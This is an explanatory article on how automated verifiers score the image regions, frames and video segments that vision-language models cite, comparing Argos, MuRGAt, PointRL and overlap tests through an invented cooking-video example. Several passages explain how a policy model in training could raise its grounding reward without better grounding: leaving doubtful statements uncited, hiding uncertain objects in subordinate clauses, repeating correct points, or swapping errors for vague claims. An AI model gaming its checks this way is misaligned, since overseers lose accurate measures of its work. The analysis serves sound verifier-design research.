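# How automated verifiers check the image regions, frames and video segments that vision-language models cite

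## What it means to check a visual citation

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images or video and text as input and produces text. Asked how many dogs are in a photograph, it writes a number, often after some sentences of reasoning. Some of these models also cite, within their text, the spot in the image or the moment in the video that is supposed to support a sentence. Grounding is the match between the text of a response and the part of the image or video it cites. A verifier is an automated procedure that tests the citations in a response and returns a grounding score. The model whose output the verifier tests is called the policy model, a term from reinforcement learning, and it may be in training at the time.

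Visual citations need checking because a model can cite the wrong part of an image or video. It generates the coordinates "(412, 305)" the same way as the rest of its text, one token at a time, and nothing in that process ensures that the pixel at (412, 305) belongs to the object named in the sentence.

Visual citations commonly take four forms. A point is a pair of pixel coordinates attached to the name of an object. A box is a rectangle around an object. *MeSD* (2026), a training method for video models, prompts the model to give an object's name, its box and the time in seconds whenever it mentions the object. A frame citation gives one frame number or timestamp, without coordinates, and the statement attached to it is a frame description. A video segment has a start and an end. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models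 to cite segments with the channel they came from, such as the audio from 0:42 to 0:46.

### An answer about a cooking video

Take an invented case. A policy model receives a cooking video as 40 still frames, one per second, each 640 pixels wide and 360 high. The question is what the cook adds to the pan after the onions. The model responds:

> In frame 12 the chopped onions are in the frying pan at (412, 305), and a wooden spoon lies next to the stove at (590, 340). In frame 20 the cook is holding a red bowl. From frame 21 to frame 27 the cook adds diced tomatoes to the pan.

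A claim is one checkable statement and the place or time it cites. This response has four claims: two points (onions, spoon), one frame description (the red bowl) and one segment-level claim (the tomatoes going in). The last sentence is the answer and has no citation. A model that used boxes would have marked the onions with a rectangle, say with corners at (350, 260) and (480, 350), instead of a point.

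Suppose the video supports every claim except the one about the spoon. The object next to the stove is a pair of metal tongs, and frame 12 shows no wooden spoon. The answer is right, and three of the four claims are correct.

### Three questions that come apart

A program can check whether the answer is right by comparing "tomatoes" with a reference answer, without using the citations. Most benchmarks for these models have worked this way.

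Checking a visual citation means asking whether the cited place shows what the text describes. The citation for the onions passes this check and the one for the spoon fails, and the correct answer doesn't affect either result. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that either the answer or the citation can be wrong while the other is right, using a benchmark of 1,157 questions whose evidence people had verified pixel by pixel. Asked about some stained-glass windows, several models correctly answered that they were circular but marked irrelevant parts of the picture. Asked where a blue vehicle stood in relation to a truck, models marked the vehicle accurately but answered that it was to the right when it was ahead.

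This problem is not rare. Wan and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro answered with 86.0% accuracy on Video-MMMU, a set of questions about instructional videos, but human annotators gave its citations 24.8 out of 100 for how well they supported the facts attached to them. The annotators checked only ten questions from that benchmark, so the exact score could easily change, but the small sample probably doesn't explain a gap of about sixty points.

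*VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale, with 500 hard questions about mostly long videos. As of August 2026, the best of 19 models answered 24.8% correctly. It got both the answer and the time right on 14.2%, and no model exceeded 1.8% when the boxes also had to be right. People who tried 50 of the questions scored 67.6%, 63.5% and 55.8% on the same three measures. Some of the drop in scores is an artefact, because only 320 of the 500 questions have both reference times and boxes, and the rest count as failures. That caps the strictest score at 64%, still far above 1.8%. The researchers also asked for the times and boxes in separate prompts, so the scores measure whether a model can find the evidence on request and don't directly measure the citations it would put in its own answer.

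A citation can be accurate even if the model did not rely on the cited place to produce its answer. For example, tomatoes follow onions in many recipes, so a policy model could produce "tomatoes" from the question alone and attach an accurate citation to frames 21 to 27 afterwards. Comparing the text with the frames cannot detect this. Detecting it requires experiments on the policy model itself, such as altering the frames to see whether the answer changes. A grounding score measures only the match between the text and the cited place, though people often read it as a measure of reliance too.

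### The models that do the checking

A verifier for images is mostly an arrangement of other models, of four types.

An open-vocabulary detector, such as Grounding DINO, takes an image and a phrase like "wooden spoon" and returns boxes around whatever matches. It accepts nearly any noun phrase, whereas older detectors could find only a fixed list of categories. A mask model, such as SAM-2, takes a box or a point and returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object there. A pointing model takes a phrase and returns coordinates, which helps with charts and maps, where detectors trained on photographs do badly. All three are called grounding models because they locate things. The fourth type, the multimodal judge, is a general vision-language model that takes a picture or a series of frames along with a description and returns a verdict on whether they match.

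Detectors and judges check different claims because they have different weaknesses. Models trained to reason about images can handle complicated questions but usually output only text, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering*, while grounding models mark precise pixels but fail on anything beyond a simple phrase. A detector can therefore check "the onions", but "the cook tips diced tomatoes into the pan" goes to a judge because a box can't show whether an event happened.

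Visual citations are checked automatically mainly because having people check them takes so much labour. Wang and colleagues had annotators draw masks on six frames for every second of video and call the work exceptionally labour-intensive. Nasr Azadani and colleagues say their benchmark is small because the models it tests are not reliable enough to help build it without human control at every stage. Relying on people is even harder during training, because the policy model keeps writing new responses, each of which may mention objects that nobody thought to label. An annotator who prepared the cooking video in advance, for example, would not have recorded that it contained no wooden spoon.

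Having the policy model check itself takes the fewest resources, but there is fairly strong evidence against it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models judge answers to questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To test whether the models were simply lenient, the researchers then gave each one the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency and how persuasive each model's errors were, they found that the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when a model was judging its own error. Medical images are a hard case, and five of the models accepted wrong answers less often on everyday pictures, by 22 to 34 percentage points. The study also tested checks of whole answers, and a citation check would be narrower.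 Still, the same problem applies readily to citations, because a model that mistook tongs for a spoon is likely to do so again when it takes a second look.

An outside judge does better, but each check takes additional computation. In *When to Rethink* (2026), adding a separate judge raised the accuracy of two small models on three benchmarks, and larger judges generally helped more. However, a judge from the same family as the policy model is only partly independent of it. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models score one another's image captions, and corrected for how high each judge's scores tended to be and the quality of each model's captions. All 12 favoured their own captions, and within some model families the members favoured each other's.

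### Checking with and without human annotation

If people have annotated the evidence, a verifier can compare the citation directly with their annotations. *PointRL* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to train a model to point. The correct targets stay hidden from the model, and a program matches the predicted points to them and checks whether every target has a point, whether the count is right and whether any points are duplicates. Without annotations, the verifier can create a pseudo-reference, for example by running a detector for "onions" and treating the resulting box as if a person had drawn it. It can also have a judge assess the claim without a reference.

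Annotation specifies what the evidence should be, so a verifier that uses it can penalise a response for leaving something out. A verifier that starts from the response's own claims can test only what the response mentions, but it can test all of it, including the spoon. If an annotator marked only the pan and the seconds from 21 to 27, the annotation contains nothing to compare the spoon with. However, when a verifier starts from the claims, every mistake by the detector or the judge becomes a mistake in the score.

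### What the score is for

Researchers mainly use grounding scores to evaluate finished models and as part of the reward in training. An error in the verifier distorts a ranking when it occurs in evaluation, but changes the model itself when it occurs in training.

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question the policy model writes a group of responses, and the verifier gives each one a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which yields that response's advantage:

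$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

It then updates the policy model to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model.

Only score differences within a group matter, so a verifier does no damage if it overscores every response by the same amount. But overscoring a particular kind of response, such as those that mention many easy objects, pushes the policy model towards writing that kind.

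### Argos

Argos is the most fully described verifier that covers points, frame descriptions and video segments together. Tan, Peng and colleagues built it at Microsoft Research with three universities and presented it in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents* (2025). They designed it to provide a better training reward, because rewarding only correct final answers does not train a model to cite accurately. They wanted models for spatial reasoning and robotics whose reasoning stays grounded in what the camera shows, and they used Argos to train Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a mid-sized open model.

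They also used Argos before that stage, to filter the examples from which the model first learned to write cited reasoning. Another model, mostly GLM-4.1V, generated eight candidate responses per question, and only about 3.1% of the output was usable. The judge inside Argos is GLM-4.5V, so the policy model learned how to cite largely from a model in the same family as its judge. Given what Koyama and colleagues found about model families, that pairing deserves some suspicion.

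Microsoft Research's January 2026 blog post *Argos* describes its method as using "automated verification rather than human labeling". That is true of the cited locations, but Argos compares the final answer with a reference answer from the dataset.

Tan and colleagues call the verifier "agentic" because a model decides, for each sample, which tests to run. This planner receives the question, the reference answer, the policy model's reasoning and answer, and the image or video. It returns an ordered list chosen from six scoring functions:

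| Scoring function | What it tests | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Whether citations fit the picture | Photographs and ordinary video |
| Visual grounding, synthetic | The same | Charts, tables, diagrams, screenshots |
| Exact match | Whether the answer is identical to the reference | Yes/no, multiple choice, counts |
| Relative tolerance | Whether a number is within 5% of the reference | Measurements, ratios |
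| Semantic accuracy | Whether the answer means the same as the reference | Free text |
| Reasoning quality | The probability a larger model assigns to the answer, given the reasoning | Optional |

The planner has less freedom than the word "agentic" suggests. Its default instructions tell it to start with exactly one of the two visual functions, follow with exactly one of the three answer checks, and optionally add reasoning quality. That leaves twelve combinations for any sample with an image or video, and a few hand-written rules could probably make most of the same choices. For the cooking question, the planner should pick ordinary visual grounding and semantic accuracy, so that "diced tomatoes" would match "tomatoes".

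A parser first extracts the points, frame descriptions, video segments, reasoning and final answer from the response. The planner then makes its selection, and the scoring functions run. Grounding models test whether each point lands on the named object, while the judge scores frame descriptions and segment-level claims. Argos averages the scores within each category of claim, then across categories, to get one grounding score. Finally, it applies a gate, a rule that counts the grounding score only if the final answer is correct. The cooking response passes the gate, so its citations affect the reward, and the imaginary spoon lowers it. If the response had ended with "peppers", it would have scored zero, however accurate its citations were.

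## Turning a response into claims that can be checked

A detector needs an object's name and a location, and a judge needs a description and the frames it refers to. A policy model writes paragraphs, so the verifier first has to extract claims in these forms from the text. Extraction errors can easily go unnoticed, because the detector or judge may then correctly check the wrong claim.

### Images: a pattern match

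In Argos, the policy model writes each point as a markup tag containing the coordinates and the object's name. For images, Tan and colleagues found that a regular expression, a fixed text pattern that a program searches for, was enough to collect the tags into a list of points, each with an object's name.

The pattern ignores the sentence around the tag. In one of the paper's training examples, the question is whether any vehicle has a spare tyre on its exterior. The response places a jeep at (408, 179) and adds that a spare tyre is visible at its rear. Only the jeep is inside the tag, so the extracted claim is that there is a jeep at (408, 179). That claim would pass even if the jeep had no spare tyre, although the question was about the tyre.

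Repetition can also distort the list. In an example about counting objects, the response gives the same four points three times, twice while reasoning and once in the answer, so the pattern finds twelve points. This doesn't change the average score if every point appears equally often. But if a response has one correct and one wrong point, repeating the correct one twice more raises the average from 0.5 to 0.75, unless a later step removes the copies.

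### Video: three lists

For video, GPT-4o sorts the response's contents into lists of points, frame descriptions and segment-level claims. Each tag becomes a point with the object's name, the coordinates and any single frame number or time given in the same sentence or the clause just before. A mention of one frame or time without a tag becomes a frame description. A mention of several frames or a range of times becomes a segment-level claim with a start and an end.

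Applied to the cooking answer, with its two points written as tags, the prompt should produce this:

| List | Object or description | Point | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | chopped onions | (412, 305) | 12 |
| Points | wooden spoon | (590, 340) | 12 |
| Frame descriptions | the cook is holding a red bowl | none | 20 |
| Video segments | the cook adds diced tomatoes to the pan | none | 21 to 27 |

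GPT-4o has to copy each description word for word from the response, choosing the shortest passage that fully states the observation. It may fill in a frame or time only if the response states it outright. The cooking answer gives no times in seconds, so every time field stays null (empty), even though converting frame numbers to seconds would be easy at one frame per second. An open-ended range such as "frame 25 onwards" gets a start of 25 and a null end.

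The lists omit the first sentence's claims that the onions are in the frying pan and that the spoon is next to the stove. Frame descriptions cover only mentions without a tag, so they omit these relations too. The response would get the same score if the onions at (412, 305) were on a chopping board.

GPT-4o also has to remove duplicates, but only those with identical wording. In an example about making sushi, the policy model's reasoning includes "frames 25 to 27 show wrapping with plastic wrap", and its answer describes the same frames as "the person continuing to wrap the sushi roll in plastic". GPT-4o copies the wording exactly, so the two items differ and the event is counted twice.

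### Three hard cases

Suppose the response had read "From frame 21 to frame 27 the cook adds diced tomatoes at (420, 300)". Because the point goes with a range of frames, the rules require GPT-4o to leave the point's frame and time null. A grounding model needs a single still image, and Tan and colleagues don't specify which frame it should receive. The choice can change the result. If the tomatoes are still in the bowl in frames 21 and 22 and reach (420, 300) in frame 23, the point fails in the first frame of the range and passes in the middle one. Averaged over all seven frames, it scores 0.71.

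Other systems avoid the problem by making the policy model supply the missing information. *VisionCoach* (2026), a training method for video models, extracts an object, a time and a box together from structured tags, and rewards the model for using the tags correctly. *Think Visually Across Space and Time* (2026) generates training examples with a prompt that requires every timestamp to match an input frame exactly.

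A strict citation format can make formatting errors look like errors in perception. Wan and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni-Thinking had trouble writing valid timestamps. It scored 31.3 out of 100 for its citations on WorldSense, a set of questions about videos with sound, and 4.8 on Video-MMMU. When the researchers had it add the citations in a separate pass, the scores rose to 56.3 and 12.8. Formatting therefore seems to explain much of the failure on WorldSense but not on Video-MMMU.

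A sentence that is half true causes a different problem. Suppose a response says "In frame 20 the cook is holding a red bowl and wearing a green apron", but the apron is blue. GPT-4o will probably copy this as one description, and the judge can return only 0 or 1 for it, so it must either reject the correct detail about the bowl or accept the wrong one about the apron. Research on text suggests that wrongly accepting such claims is a real risk. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that claims with several parts, when left whole, often passed on evidence for only some of them.

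Partial credit is an alternative. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) scores each reasoning step by the share of its claims that the images support. A step with one false claim out of three gets 0.67. The paper also reports a hallucination rate, which counts that whole step as a failure.

The last hard case arises when the extracted claim copies too little of the response. If the response reads "The cook picks up the tomatoes. From frame 21 to frame 27 he adds them to the pan", the shortest matching passage is "he adds them to the pan". The judge receives only that phrase and the seven frames, so it would have to accept the claim even if the cook were adding garlic or salt instead of tomatoes.

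Copying the response exactly, though, ensures that the check applies to what the model wrote and not to a paraphrase that silently corrects it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this with text for that reason. *Video-R2* (2025) instead has a language model write one short sentence for each timestamp. That can restore a missing noun, but it also merges everything the response states about one moment into a single summary, which brings back the problem of sentences that are only partly true.

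Using a language model to rewrite claims so that they stand alone seems fairly reliable, at least for text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted and rewritten this way. Only one misstated the original, and 13 (3.2%) still made no sense without their context.

### MuRGAt: starting from the sentences

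MuRGAt is Wan and colleagues' benchmark and scoring procedure for responses that cite video and audio. It checks whether each sentence needs a citation, whereas Argos finds citations and collects the text around them.

In the first stage, a language model labels a sentence as checkable if it describes something a person could see or hear in the source, such as an action, an object, on-screen text or the absence of an object. The model excludes reasoning ("Therefore, Option A is correct"), general knowledge and opinions, but keeps sentences that mix reasoning with an observation.

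This makes it possible to measure coverage, the share of checkable sentences that carry at least one citation. If $R_v$ is the set of checkable sentences and $R_{vc}$ the set of those with a citation, then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|R_{vc}|}{|R_v|} \times 100\%$$

Excluding the final answer, the cooking response has three checkable sentences, all with citations, so its coverage is 100%. If the policy model had left out "In frame 20", coverage would fall to 67%. Argos would then not extract the red bowl, so a policy model can keep Argos from checking a doubtful statement by not citing anything for it. Leaving out the citation lowers the MuRGAt score, because MuRGAt multiplies the citation-quality score by coverage.

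Missing citations are common. Human annotators measured Gemini-3-Pro's coverage at 76.8% on WorldSense and 59.7% on Video-MMMU, and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's at 55.1% and 35.9%. But coverage is a coarse measure, because a sentence that makes five separate claims counts as covered if it has one citation.

The second stage splits each cited sentence into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be checked on their own. A language model first replaces pronouns with the nouns they refer to, using only what earlier sentences have established. For example, "He adds them to the pan" becomes "the cook adds the tomatoes to the pan". If a response begins "A man enters" and continues "The doctor sits", the first sentence must keep "a man" because the doctor is mentioned only later.

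The model then splits sentences into facts. The prompt's example is a sentence about a male character with long dreadlocks, in a pink shirt and a black vest, standing at a microphone. It yields five facts, the first of which is that a male character is present. Each fact gets the sentence's citations, unless the response placed different citations after different parts of the sentence. MuRGAt then tests the facts against the cited segments.

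How finely to split a response is a matter of judgement. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), a method for checking statements about images, calls for as few claims as possible and forbids including a general claim that a more specific one implies. By that rule, "a male character is present" should be removed because the other four facts imply it. If the vest were red, the sentence would score 80% with the redundant fact and 75% without it, so very fine splitting tends to raise the score by adding easy claims.

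Splitting a sentence can also lose part of its meaning. "The cook adds the tomatoes before the garlic" could become "the cook adds the tomatoes" and "the cook adds the garlic", which are both true even if the garlic went in first. *Atomic Visual Entailment* guards against this with a rule that keeps a clause whole if splitting would distort it.

Verifiers also need a rule for hedged claims. *IntroConformal* (2026) estimates how reliable claims about images are. It turns hedged claims into direct ones, so "possibly a wooden spoon" becomes "a wooden spoon". Argos has much the same effect on points because it keeps only the object's name, so expressing doubt doesn't help a model under either method.

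### How accurate the extraction is

Wan and colleagues tested both stages against human labels. Gemini-3-Pro did best at recognising checkable sentences, with 84.2% balanced accuracy on 580 sentences. Balanced accuracy averages the model's success rates on checkable and uncheckable sentences, so random guessing would score about 50%.

The human labels are uncertain. Annotators agreed only 73.7% of the time on whether a fact was checkable, and the researchers counted a fact as checkable if either annotator thought so, which leaves few negative examples. In a separate analysis, they found just 37 sentences that people had classed as uncheckable. If the test set contains about that many, misclassifying one changes balanced accuracy by more than a percentage point.

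For splitting, Gemini-3-Pro again had the best result, an F1 score of 81.8 on 635 examples. F1 combines how closely the model's facts match the human ones and how closely the human ones match the model's, measured by shared words, so the score doesn't mean that 81.8% of the facts were right. "The spoon is to the left of the pan" and "the spoon is to the right of the pan" contradict each other but share eight of their nine words, while a harmless rewording can lower the score. Gemini-3-Pro may also have had an advantage, because the annotators produced the reference facts by correcting its draft.

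The same model carried citations over correctly for 86.4% of facts, meaning that each had exactly the same citations as the sentence it came from. About one fact in seven therefore lost or gained a citation. Some of those differences could be right, since the prompt allows a fact to take only the citation next to it, but only 18 of the 600 annotated sentences had several citations spread through the text. In the 71 sentences with several citations together at the end, annotators assigned all of them to every fact.

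Working in small steps helped slightly. Gemini-3-Pro's F1 fell to 80.1 when it split the whole response at once, to 79.8 when it did not replace pronouns, and to 78.8 when it replaced pronouns and split the sentence in one pass. The finished pipeline uses the cheaper Gemini-3-Flash for splitting, which had an F1 of 81.4 and carried over 85.3% of citations correctly.

Rahman and colleagues used a grammatical parser instead of a large language model. On 200 reasoning steps labelled by hand, 91% of what it extracted was correct, and it found 84% of what it should have.

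### Claims that cannot be checked

Some extracted claims cannot be checked. Rahman and colleagues put 14.2% of steps in this group. Of these, 42% were abstract, 31% involved something hidden from view, 18% had unclear references and 9% described relations too complex for the tools. One of their detectors recognizes only 80 kinds of object, so a claim about any other kind counts as uncheckable even when the object is plainly visible.

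A verifier can drop unverifiable claims, give them a neutral score or count them as unsupported. Rahman and colleagues drop them by default. *DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on splitting text into claims, argues for filtering them out because treating every statement as checkable can unfairly penalise a model for examples and hypotheticals. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), also about text, gives unverifiable claims a separate label but does not count them as supported.

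When Rahman and colleagues tried all three treatments, their ranking of eight models hardly changed. The rank correlation was 0.98, about what results from two neighbouring models swapping places. That is reassuring for comparing models as different as the eight they tested, which ranged from one with 151 million parameters to GPT-4o. It is less reassuring for training, where the comparison is between responses from the same model to the same question. The scores below are for responses with four claims, with neutral set at 0.5:

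| Claims in the response | Dropped | Neutral | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 supported, 2 wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 supported, 1 wrong, 1 uncheckable | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 2 supported, 2 uncheckable | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If uncheckable claims are dropped from the score, replacing the errors with vague statements doubles the score of a response that has two correct claims and two errors. Training on that score would therefore reward vagueness. Counting every uncheckable statement as unsupported removes this incentive but also penalises ordinary reasoning.

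It is probably better to treat the cases differently. A sentence such as "so the tomatoes must come after the onions" makes no new visual claim, so a verifier can remove it before checking, as MuRGAt does. If the response cites frame 20 for a bowl that is hidden behind the cook's arm, it seems fair to count the claim as unsupported, because the frame doesn't show the bowl. If the detector can't recognize the object, the problem is in the verifier, and a neutral score or no score makes more sense.

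### How an extraction error reaches the score

With correct extraction, the onions pass and the spoon fails, so the cooking response averages 0.5 for points. Its frame description and its segment-level claim each score 1. Argos averages the three categories to get 0.83. The table shows what happens if the detector and the judge make no mistakes but GPT-4o does, assuming that no bowl is visible in frame 12:

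| Extraction | Points | Frame descriptions | Video segments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Misses the spoon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Misses the onions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Assigns the red bowl to frame 12 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The wrong frame number affects the score most because the bowl description is the only frame description and so accounts for a third of the score. Missing the invented spoon makes the response tie with one that didn't invent it, so training no longer favours the more accurate response.

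In MuRGAt, errors can also affect the final score through coverage, the share of checkable sentences that have citations. Suppose a response has ten checkable sentences, eight of them with citations, and scores 75 for citation quality. Its coverage is 80%, so its final score is 80% of 75, or 60. If the language model mistakes two uncited sentences of reasoning for observations, coverage drops to eight out of twelve and the final score to 50, even though the citations are the same.

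Missing claims at random during extraction mostly adds noise, because the verifier loses correct and incorrect claims alike. Attaching the wrong frame or time to a claim is worse on average, because it usually makes a true claim fail but seldom makes a false one pass. Errors that depend on wording are the most serious in training. For example, if GPT-4o reliably misses objects mentioned in subordinate clauses, the policy model can raise its score by putting objects it is unsure about in those clauses.

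## Checking a point or a box against the image

Once the verifier has a label and a location, such as "chopped onions" at (412, 305) in frame 12, it has to check whether the onions are there. Verifiers do this in three ways, which measure different things and can give different results for the same citation.

In a point test, a mask model marks every pixel that belongs to the onions, and the citation passes if its point falls on a marked pixel. In an overlap test, the verifier compares the policy model's box with a reference box, usually one that an annotator drew. It calculates their intersection over union, or IoU, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

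$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In a judge test, the verifier crops the cited region and asks a multimodal judge whether it shows the claimed object, such as chopped onions. The test doesn't require a reference location.

Suppose an annotator drew a box around the onions with corners at (360, 265) and (490, 355), and the policy model's box runs from (350, 260) to (480, 350). Each box covers 11,700 pixels. They share 10,200 and together cover 13,200, so the IoU is 0.77. A common rule counts anything above 0.5 as correct. The table compares this box with two others that the model might have cited, using the middle of each box for the point test:

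| Box cited for "chopped onions" | Point test | IoU | Judge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly off, as above | Pass | 0.77 | Probably a pass |
| The whole pan, from (300, 230) to (540, 358) | Pass | 0.38 | Probably a pass, perhaps with a lower grade for the box |
| More onions on a chopping board, which the annotator didn't mark | Depends on which onions the mask covers | 0 | Probably a pass |

The point test doesn't account for the size of the cited region. The overlap test does, but it rejects good evidence that nobody annotated. The judge can accept that evidence, but only if it correctly identifies what the region shows.

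### From a label to a score in Argos

Argos uses the point test. For each point $i$, the response supplies coordinates $(x_i, y_i)$ and a label $o_i$. An open-vocabulary detector $g$ searches the image for the label and returns a box, which serves as the pseudo-reference. A mask model $h$ then turns the box into a mask $M_i$, a grid the size of the image with a 1 at every pixel of the object and a 0 everywhere else. The verifier looks up the value at the cited pixel:

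$$b_i = g(o_i), \qquad M_i = h(b_i), \qquad s_i = \mathbf{1}[M_i(x_i, y_i) = 1]$$

The last expression equals 1 if the pixel belongs to the object and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a response with $N$ points is the mean:

$$R_{\text{spatial}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

For the onions, the detector might return a box from (352, 258) to (478, 348). The mask model keeps the pixels in the box that show onion and drops the pan around the edge. The grid has a 1 at (412, 305), so the point scores 1. A point at (356, 262) would be inside the same box but would probably fall on bare metal and score 0. For "wooden spoon" at (590, 340), the detector should find nothing, so there is no mask and the point scores 0. The mean for the two cited points is 0.5. Detectors often return a box even when the object is absent, as the next section discusses.

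The mask matters most for thin objects. A spoon 100 pixels long and 10 wide, lying at 45 degrees, needs a box about 78 pixels on each side and fills a sixth of it. If Argos checked only whether a point fell inside the box, five out of six points in the box would miss the spoon and still pass.

The detector receives the label but not the cited coordinates, so it has to find the object on its own. This makes the test harder to fool than one where a judge looks at a location the policy model has already chosen and named.

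Coordinates also need a common scale. Tan and colleagues prepared their training examples with a pointing model, Molmo-7B, which gives positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Their policy model uses pixels, so they had to convert the positions. Other systems use a scale from 0 to 1,000. On that scale, (412, 305) in a frame of 640 by 360 pixels means the pixel at about (264, 110), which is far from the onions. A verifier that used the wrong scale would fail nearly every point, no matter how accurately the policy model located objects.

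### Charts, maps and screenshots

For charts, maps and screenshots, Argos replaces the detector with a pointing model, which returns a point for the label. The mask model then expands that point into a mask, and the rest of the test stays the same.

In one training example, the question is which continent is highlighted on a world map. The response places a point at (427, 346) and labels it "green landmass at the southernmost part of the map". To check this, the pointing model would have to find Antarctica from that phrase, and the mask model would have to expand the resulting point into a mask that reaches the coastline. The verifier would then check whether (427, 346) lies within the mask.

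The starting point gives the mask model less information than a box would. A point on a bar in a chart could refer to that bar, all the bars of that colour or the whole plot, while a box limits how far the mask can spread. If the mask covers the whole plot, a citation of the wrong bar passes. For a written label on a screenshot, the mask may instead be too small, covering only the strokes of the letters, so a point between two letters fails. The test is therefore probably less reliable on charts than on photographs, although Tan and colleagues don't measure its accuracy on either.

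### Two cups, a tyre and an onion ring

The formula gives one box per label, but Tan and colleagues don't specify which box to use when the detector finds several. Suppose a photograph shows two identical cups, and the policy model puts a point on each, labeling both "cup". If the detector returns the left cup both times, the point on the right cup fails and this correct response scores 0.5, while a response that put both points on the left cup would score 1. If the verifier instead combines the masks of everything the detector finds, both responses score 1, even though the second missed a cup.

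A more specific label can help. In Tan and colleagues' example about counting objects, each label, such as "large brown cylinder" or "small brown sphere", fits only one object. This doesn't work for a row of identical cups unless the detector can handle a phrase as complex as "second cup from the left". Such a case is realistic, since some of their smaller experiments involved training on PixMo-Count, a dataset of questions about how many of something an image contains.

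The point test also doesn't reliably distinguish a part from the whole object. In the previous section's example of a jeep with a spare tyre, a point on the tyre with the label "jeep" passes, since the tyre belongs to the jeep. This usually does no harm. But if the label is "spare tyre" and the point is on the driver's door, a detector that can't pick out the tyre may return a box around the whole jeep, and the point then passes even though it marks the wrong part. The overlap test is much stricter about parts and wholes. If a box of 30 by 30 pixels around the tyre is given as the location of a jeep that measures 120 by 90 pixels, the IoU is 0.08.

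The point test is too strict for ring-shaped objects. A model that points at the centre of objects will point into the hole in an onion ring. The mask is 0 there, so the citation fails, though most people would accept it. The same happens with a wreath, a roll of tape or a cup's handle.

*Thinking with Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in the training data. It uses the mask pixel farthest from the mask's edge as the example point for the model to imitate. On the onion ring, that pixel is halfway across the band. A model trained on such examples should learn to point at the onion rather than the hole, although the paper's scoring, like that of Argos, still gives no credit for a point in the hole.

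### How overlap depends on size

An overlap test treats the same error in pixels very differently depending on the size of the object. If a box of width $w$ shifts sideways by $d$ pixels, the part it shares with its old position is $w - d$ wide and the area they cover together is $w + d$ wide. The height cancels out:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w - d}{w + d}$$

If a predicted box is the same size as the reference box but shifted sideways, their intersection over union stays at or above 0.5 as long as the shift is no more than a third of the width. This allows a shift of less than 7 pixels for a box 20 pixels wide and about 67 pixels for one 200 pixels wide.

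| Error in the predicted box | Object of 20 × 20 pixels | Object of 200 × 200 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels too far right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 pixels too far right and 5 too low | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 5 pixels too large on every side | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 20 pixels too far right | 0 | 0.82 |

Some of this is reasonable, because 5 pixels is a quarter of the small object's width, and a box that misses that much of an object is a worse box. But the reference box has errors too. Two careful annotators could easily differ by a few pixels about where a blurred spoon ends, which hardly matters for a large object but can decide whether a citation of a small one passes.

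*SER* (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives this sensitivity as a reason to use a judge instead of overlap as the training reward. Zhang and colleagues, however, prefer box overlap to a point test as feedback because the overlap score rises gradually as the box improves, whereas a point gets the same score anywhere on the object and zero outside it.

Intersection over union (IoU) gives the policy model a measure of its progress only while its predicted box overlaps the reference box. If the boxes don't overlap, IoU is 0, whether they are one pixel apart or on opposite sides of the image. Most predicted boxes miss early in training, so the model has little to learn from at that stage.

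### Rewarding points against stored annotations

*PointRL* keeps the point test but gives partial credit for near misses. Its reference is a stored region, usually from a human annotation. A point inside the region scores 1. For a point outside, the score falls with the distance $d$ to the nearest edge:

$$s = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ is 40 pixels for most tasks and 50 for counting. A cap keeps the score for a miss below the score for a hit. The cap is 0.70 if the region is a mask, lower if it is a box (which contains background), and 0.35 if the location is only a rough guess. A point in the hole of the onion ring, 15 pixels from the onion, would score 0.93 without the cap and 0.70 with it.

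The partial credit is generous. With a mask, any point within about 34 pixels of the object gets the full 0.70, so pointing at the cup next to the right one can earn more than two-thirds of the credit. That would make the score a poor evaluation metric, but it matters less in training because a hit still scores higher than a miss.

The method then pairs points with targets one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total score, so a second point on the same cup can't earn the same credit again. Half of the basic reward is the quality of these pairs, averaged over both the points and the targets. The other half is the product of the scores for coverage, count and duplicates (points within 5 pixels of each other). The penalty is larger for too few points than for too many. Some instructions define the target relative to a marked starting point, such as the face of the person the marker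 is on. To prevent a shortcut, the method caps the score at about 0.25 if the model stays at the marker and misses the target.

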